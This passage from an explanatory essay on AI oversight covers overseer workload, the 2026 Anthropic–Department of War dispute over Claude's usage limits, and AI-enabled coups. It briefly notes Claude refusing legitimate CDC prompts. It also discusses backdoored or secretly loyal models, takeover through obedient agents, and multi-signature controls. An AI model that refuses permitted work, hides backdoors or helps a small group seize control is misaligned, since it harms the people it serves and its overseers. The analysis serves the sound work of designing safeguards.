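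These workers had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records. The radiologists also had their own evidence, the scan, but had to make a difficult judgement from it. Anna's task would be closer to that of the hotline workers if her screen showed the employer's name and address as well as a recommendation to stop the payments. The study covered only one office and one kind of fault, so it shows that oversight can work under good conditions but not how often offices have those conditions.

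Having people decide before they see a computer's advice can also help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that made people think before accepting the advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply adding explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a vendor that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably choose a less effective one.

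Overseers also need enough time. Green told the Financial Times that they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). Ben reviews sixty proposals in a four-hour morning, which gives him four minutes for each. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers but sets no limit on cases per day.

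Novak may be the person best placed to catch the mistake, because he knows where he works. If the office wrote to him before ending his payments and named the employer, he could correct it with one phone call. Anna would then have new information and a specific question to answer, which is easier than looking for a rare error in a long list. This wouldn't help claimants who don't open their letters or can't understand them, so the office would still need to check some cases that nobody had disputed.

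The office could also test its overseers with planted errors, as long as a safeguard keeps the test from affecting a real payment. If Anna and her colleagues caught only two in ten, the office could cut their caseload, change the screen or stop using the system. Article 26 does not prevent a deployer from doing this. To require such tests of every public authority, as Green's proposal implies, the EU would have to add test results to the assessment that the office already sends to the market surveillance authority.

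## Who sets the limits: military AI and concentrated control

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to lift its last two limits on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a risk to national security. Unlike in the benefits office, where everybody accepts that management decides on the roles, the supplier and the government each claimed the final say over the limits.

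Much of the public record comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in that order on 27 August. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Department in a parallel case under a different law.

### Two limits on paper

The Department has used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

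No software enforced these two limits. Lin calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and once a model was running on the Department's systems, the company could not access, alter or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Claude's training might have led it to refuse some forbidden requests, but if it did not refuse, an analyst could have broken the policy without Anthropic finding out.

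The Department had accepted this arrangement for some time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### What each side demanded

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every Department contract for AI services.

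Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

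Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The government then took four measures:

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's order of the same day | Military contractors may do no business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under section 3252, a procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Set aside by Lin |
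| Designation under a 2018 supply chain security law | Lets the Department remove Claude and bar its use in Department work | Upheld on appeal, 2–1 |

The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban on all business with contractors. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department.

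Some civilian agencies withdrew access within hours, while the Department gave its own units 180 days to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that the military was using Claude in its war with Iran to help process intelligence and targeting data, and that the phase-out was meant to avoid disrupting critical operations. An organisation that has built its work around one supplier's model needs months to replace that model, even though revoking a token can take seconds.

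On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department may keep Claude out of its supply chain. It could have stopped buying Claude without any designation, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its vendors.

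### The case for leaving the decision to government

Voters can remove a government, and courts can review what it does. Both have much less control over a company's managers. If a supplier can forbid lawful operations, unelected managers decide part of a country's defence policy. Amodei accepted in his statement of 26 February that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

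Someone also has to interpret the contract terms, perhaps in the middle of an operation, and decide, for example, whether a large search of phone records counts as mass surveillance. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be a poor form of escalation, because the person answering would have no public authority and might know little about the operation.

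Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the appeals court's opinion, reports that media accounts in the record linked the executive's question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it, though a commander could still worry that the company would interfere in a later operation.

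The Department's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such access, the government argued that the company could build unwanted behaviour into the next version of the model. The appeals court accepted this argument, and its majority said the Department could not rely on models "trapped in amber", so it would keep depending on whatever Anthropic trained into each update. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail.

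Refusals sometimes obstruct legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. During a battle, there might be no time to fix a similar problem.

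### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic argued that it knew how its models fail. Based on its own testing, it did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. A customer may know far more than Anthropic about war but less about where a particular model fails.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold several sets of records that reveal little until a model combines them for millions of people. If no law prohibits combining them, an "all lawful uses" term doesn't prevent it.

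Anthropic also refused openly, and it repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another vendor. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, wrote that Congress had not aimed the 2018 law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

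The practical disagreement may have been narrow. Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have had little effect on the Department's ordinary operations. But the Department would still have had to accept a supplier's reading of borderline cases, and Anthropic would have had to trust that the policy wouldn't change.

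Parnell's phrase "human involvement" is also vague. It could describe an officer who selects a target after studying the evidence, or one who has a few seconds to approve a target that software selected. The second officer would be in a worse position than Ben with his sixty payment proposals.

Neither side's rules were very stable. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and Hegseth changed the terms of the Department's AI contracts with one memorandum. The Department's internal oversight was also limited. A Government Accountability Office audit found that the Department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to a Bot Mutiny report linked in the outlet's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of February 2026, the Department had filled three of its ten posts for responsible AI.

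### The checks on the Secretary

Section 3252 gives the Secretary a drastic power, but the law and the Department's own regulations require other people to take part before he uses it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared those requirements with the record:

| Requirement | What the Department did |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it |
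| A reasoned finding that no less intrusive measure would work | Hegseth stated that none was available, and the record contains no analysis |
| A notice to Congress discussing the less intrusive measures | The Department sent six identical notices without that discussion |

Michael said his office had taken over risk assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025. That may be a sensible use of expertise, but it removed the separation the regulation required, because Michael was judging the danger while also trying to win the negotiation. Hegseth had already announced the result on 27 February, before the 2 March date on Michael's four-page assessment. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and the next day Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

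The appeals court was more forgiving about procedure. Anthropic had received no advance notice of the designation under the 2018 law, but it got the Department's reasons on 19 March and was able to respond. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had made its case and lost. This is weak protection for a company, because an official who has publicly committed to a decision is less likely to be swayed by objections than one who hears them before deciding.

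The two laws also define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that open insistence on a contract term isn't such a risk. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", and the appeals court held that this person need not have a bad motive. The court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, the narrower law.

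The judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, relying partly on Hegseth's and Trump's posts about the company's rhetoric and ideology. The appeals majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential.

### A coup that needs fewer people

The dispute was about two uses of one model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much larger danger, that a small group, or even one person, could use control over very capable AI to seize power. Forethought's summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try, and says it could happen in established democracies too.

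The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. Each of them can refuse, delay or warn somebody, so a plot that needs many people can fail at many points.

A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. If a plot needs N people and each independently refuses with probability q, the chance that nobody refuses is

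(1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose each person has only a 1% chance of refusing:

| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

Real people don't decide independently. They may all obey because each fears being the only one to refuse, or all refuse once a few have done so. Plotters also choose helpers they trust, and one refusal may not stop the plot. Even so, if AI did the work of 990 of the 1,000 people, there would be far fewer points at which a person could stop it.

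Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They identify three ways it would raise the risk.

A company or ministry could build AI agents that are loyal only to whoever runs it, whereas soldiers swear loyalty to a country or its constitution. If the head of a ministry staffed by such agents gave an unlawful order, no subordinate would have a competing duty to the country or its constitution.

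AI could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A developer might train a model to behave normally in tests and serve the developer's interests later. Michael expressed a related fear when he called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. During the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao also called AI a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The concern is reasonable but applies equally to a supplier that accepts every term a government proposes. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model.

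Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan and carry out an attack, while everyone else had only weaker systems for defense. The argument is about what a later official could do with the "full, unrestricted access" for lawful purposes that Hegseth demanded. His demand doesn't show that anyone was planning such an attack. A military has ordinary reasons to want this access, such as avoiding a negotiation with a supplier during a crisis.

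For the danger to be as great as Davidson and colleagues suggest, AI would have to replace people who use physical force as well as planners and analysts, and the plotters would need a real advantage over rivals with AI of their own. The first condition depends on how many weapons and vehicles software can operate, and it may become easier to meet. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny.

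### Four safeguards

If the danger comes from a few people controlling many obedient agents, the most direct safeguard is to give nobody unrestricted access. A head of government may need very capable agents, but doesn't need the combined power to change what they will refuse, switch off their logs and deploy them against any target. Dividing these permissions hardly hinders routine work, since few tasks require all of them.

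A second safeguard is to require several parties to approve any change to the limits themselves, which applies separation of duties to the permission table. The benefits office doesn't have this safeguard, because its security officer can change any role alone.

Independent overseers should also be able to read the logs. In the Anthropic dispute, the company had no access to the Department's prompts. Secrecy was a good reason for that, but it meant Anthropic couldn't check whether the Department kept to the contract. An inspector with a security clearance who reports to the legislature could check this without sending military secrets to a company.

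The fourth safeguard is to train the systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that human refusal gives. It is the hardest of the four to rely on. Some of OpenAI's research agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack succeeded without them. If an operator can start another copy whenever one refuses, the safeguard works only if the model refuses almost every time.

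A model may also misjudge which orders are unlawful. It usually can't verify the facts behind an order, and an enemy could plant a document that makes a lawful order look like a crime. Refusal should therefore be limited to a short, published list of plainly unlawful acts, such as using force to stop an election. When an order's legality is in doubt, the system should pause and escalate to a person outside the chain of command that gave the order.

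### Removing an agent's limit

Suppose a defence ministry runs an agent that searches intelligence records. It may search for named foreign suspects, but the software blocks bulk searches of citizens' records. A colonel asks the ministry to remove the block because he believes an attack is coming.

In the first version, one administrator, Daniel, controls the agent's permissions. The colonel phones him and says the minister has agreed. Daniel doesn't know whether this is true, but he can see that if he refuses, people might die and he might lose his job. He removes the block in two minutes. If he had refused, the minister could have replaced him. The log correctly records that Daniel made an authorised change, but the ministry keeps the log, so nobody outside the ministry learns of the change. The block stays off after the emergency because no one has a reason to restore it.

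In the second version, the change needs signatures from three officials, each with a separate signing key: the ministry's head of operations, an inspector appointed by parliament, and a judge. The colonel must submit a written request that specifies the records, the purpose, and an end time.

The inspector asks the head of operations why he needs every citizen's records. He has twelve suspects, so she proposes a 72-hour search of the records connected to them. He confirms that this is enough, and the judge finds it lawful. All three sign the same text. The records system checks the signatures, allows the narrower search, and restores the block after three days. Parliament's oversight committee receives a copy of the log.

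The records system has to do the checking, because otherwise the colonel could use a different agent without the block. The Department could similarly turn to other vendors when Anthropic refused its terms. Daniel also must not be able to replace the program that verifies signatures, or he could still remove the limit alone. Any change to that program or to the list of officials should require the same three signatures.

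The system could accept one official's signature for a change that only narrows what the agent may do, and require all three for any other change. It could identify narrowing changes by comparing the new rules with the old ones, as Progent does. The inspector could then stop the search at once if she found the colonel misusing it.

Three signatures also create more chances to block a justified request. Suppose each official would approve 20% of improper requests and refuse 10% of proper ones, and that they decide independently:

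| Rule | Improper requests approved | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | 20% | 10% |
| Any two of three officials | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three officials | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three officials to approve gives by far the best protection against abuse, but it refuses more than a quarter of proper requests. The two-of-three rule does better than one administrator on both counts. A ministry could use that rule for reversible changes and require all three officials for changes that could give somebody lasting control, such as switching off the logs. These figures assume that the officials simply vote. If they can ask questions and narrow the request, as the inspector did, they will probably refuse fewer proper requests.

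### When there is no time for three signatures

If the attack were an hour away and the judge unreachable, waiting for all three signatures could lead to deaths. The ministry could prepare for this with an emergency rule that lets any two officials approve a narrow search for 24 hours. The system would notify the third immediately, and only all three could extend the search. For threats that leave only minutes, such as an incoming missile, even two signatures take too long, so the officials have to decide in advance what the system may do and under which conditions.

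The emergency rule needs a fixed time limit because an official who wants more power has a reason to call everything urgent. In its petition, Anthropic complained that Hegseth had skipped advance notice by invoking urgency "in a single conclusory sentence". The Department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and Lin found that it had shown no urgency that justified skipping notice. The appeals majority held that the need to move quickly allowed the Department to hear Anthropic after the exclusion. Judges who examined the matter for months disagreed about this, so a system shouldn't depend on the requester's description of the emergency.

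Courts may also be reluctant to intervene while fighting continues, and intervening only after a war would do little for people harmed during it. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

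### When one person controls the approvers

Requiring three officials to sign adds little protection if one person can dismiss all of them. All three might then approve an improper request whenever that person insisted, so the chance of approval would be close to 20% instead of 0.8%. This happens easily inside one department, as the record on section 3252 shows. The regulation required several senior officials to take part, but all of them worked under the Secretary, who had already announced the decision.

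For this reason, the officials in the example come from a ministry, a parliament and a court. Fixed terms would also prevent the minister from removing an inspector for refusing. A leader whose party controls all three institutions could still capture them over several years. Even so, the approvals would leave three sets of records and give more people the chance to object, which a call to Daniel would not.

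A captured overseer can also abuse the power to refuse. An inspector who opposed the government could block every request for political reasons. The ministry should be able to appeal to a second judge, and the inspector should have to give written reasons that parliament can read.

### Whether safeguards give suppliers a veto

The three-signature rule gives no vote to the company that built the agent. In the example, before the ministry signs a contract, the company could refuse to sell the agent, or could publish the uses it won't support. It would have no role once an operation had begun, which avoids the real-time phone call that Michael objected to.

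A model trained to refuse certain orders gives its developer some lasting influence. The ministry can limit this by testing each new version, including its refusals, before replacing the old one. According to Lin's ruling, the Department and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before approving it, and a deployed model doesn't change by itself. Testing is less reliable at finding behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden, so a ministry would be safer with agents from two suppliers than from one.

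Agreeing to a contract term doesn't prevent hidden behaviour either. The government told Lin's court that, whatever its contractual rights, Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. If that was the danger, accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February would not have removed it.

A supplier's refusal comes closer to a veto when fewer others can supply the product. Hegseth had other vendors to choose from, so Anthropic could keep Claude out of certain uses but couldn't stop the government from pursuing them. A refusal also does little to protect the public when the customer can buy from a more willing competitor. If only one company had a sufficiently capable model, its refusal would come much closer to deciding policy, and there would be a stronger reason to object to it.

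Congress could settle the two disputed limits by passing laws on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those laws would bind every supplier and every Secretary, and "all lawful uses" would exclude whatever Congress had prohibited.
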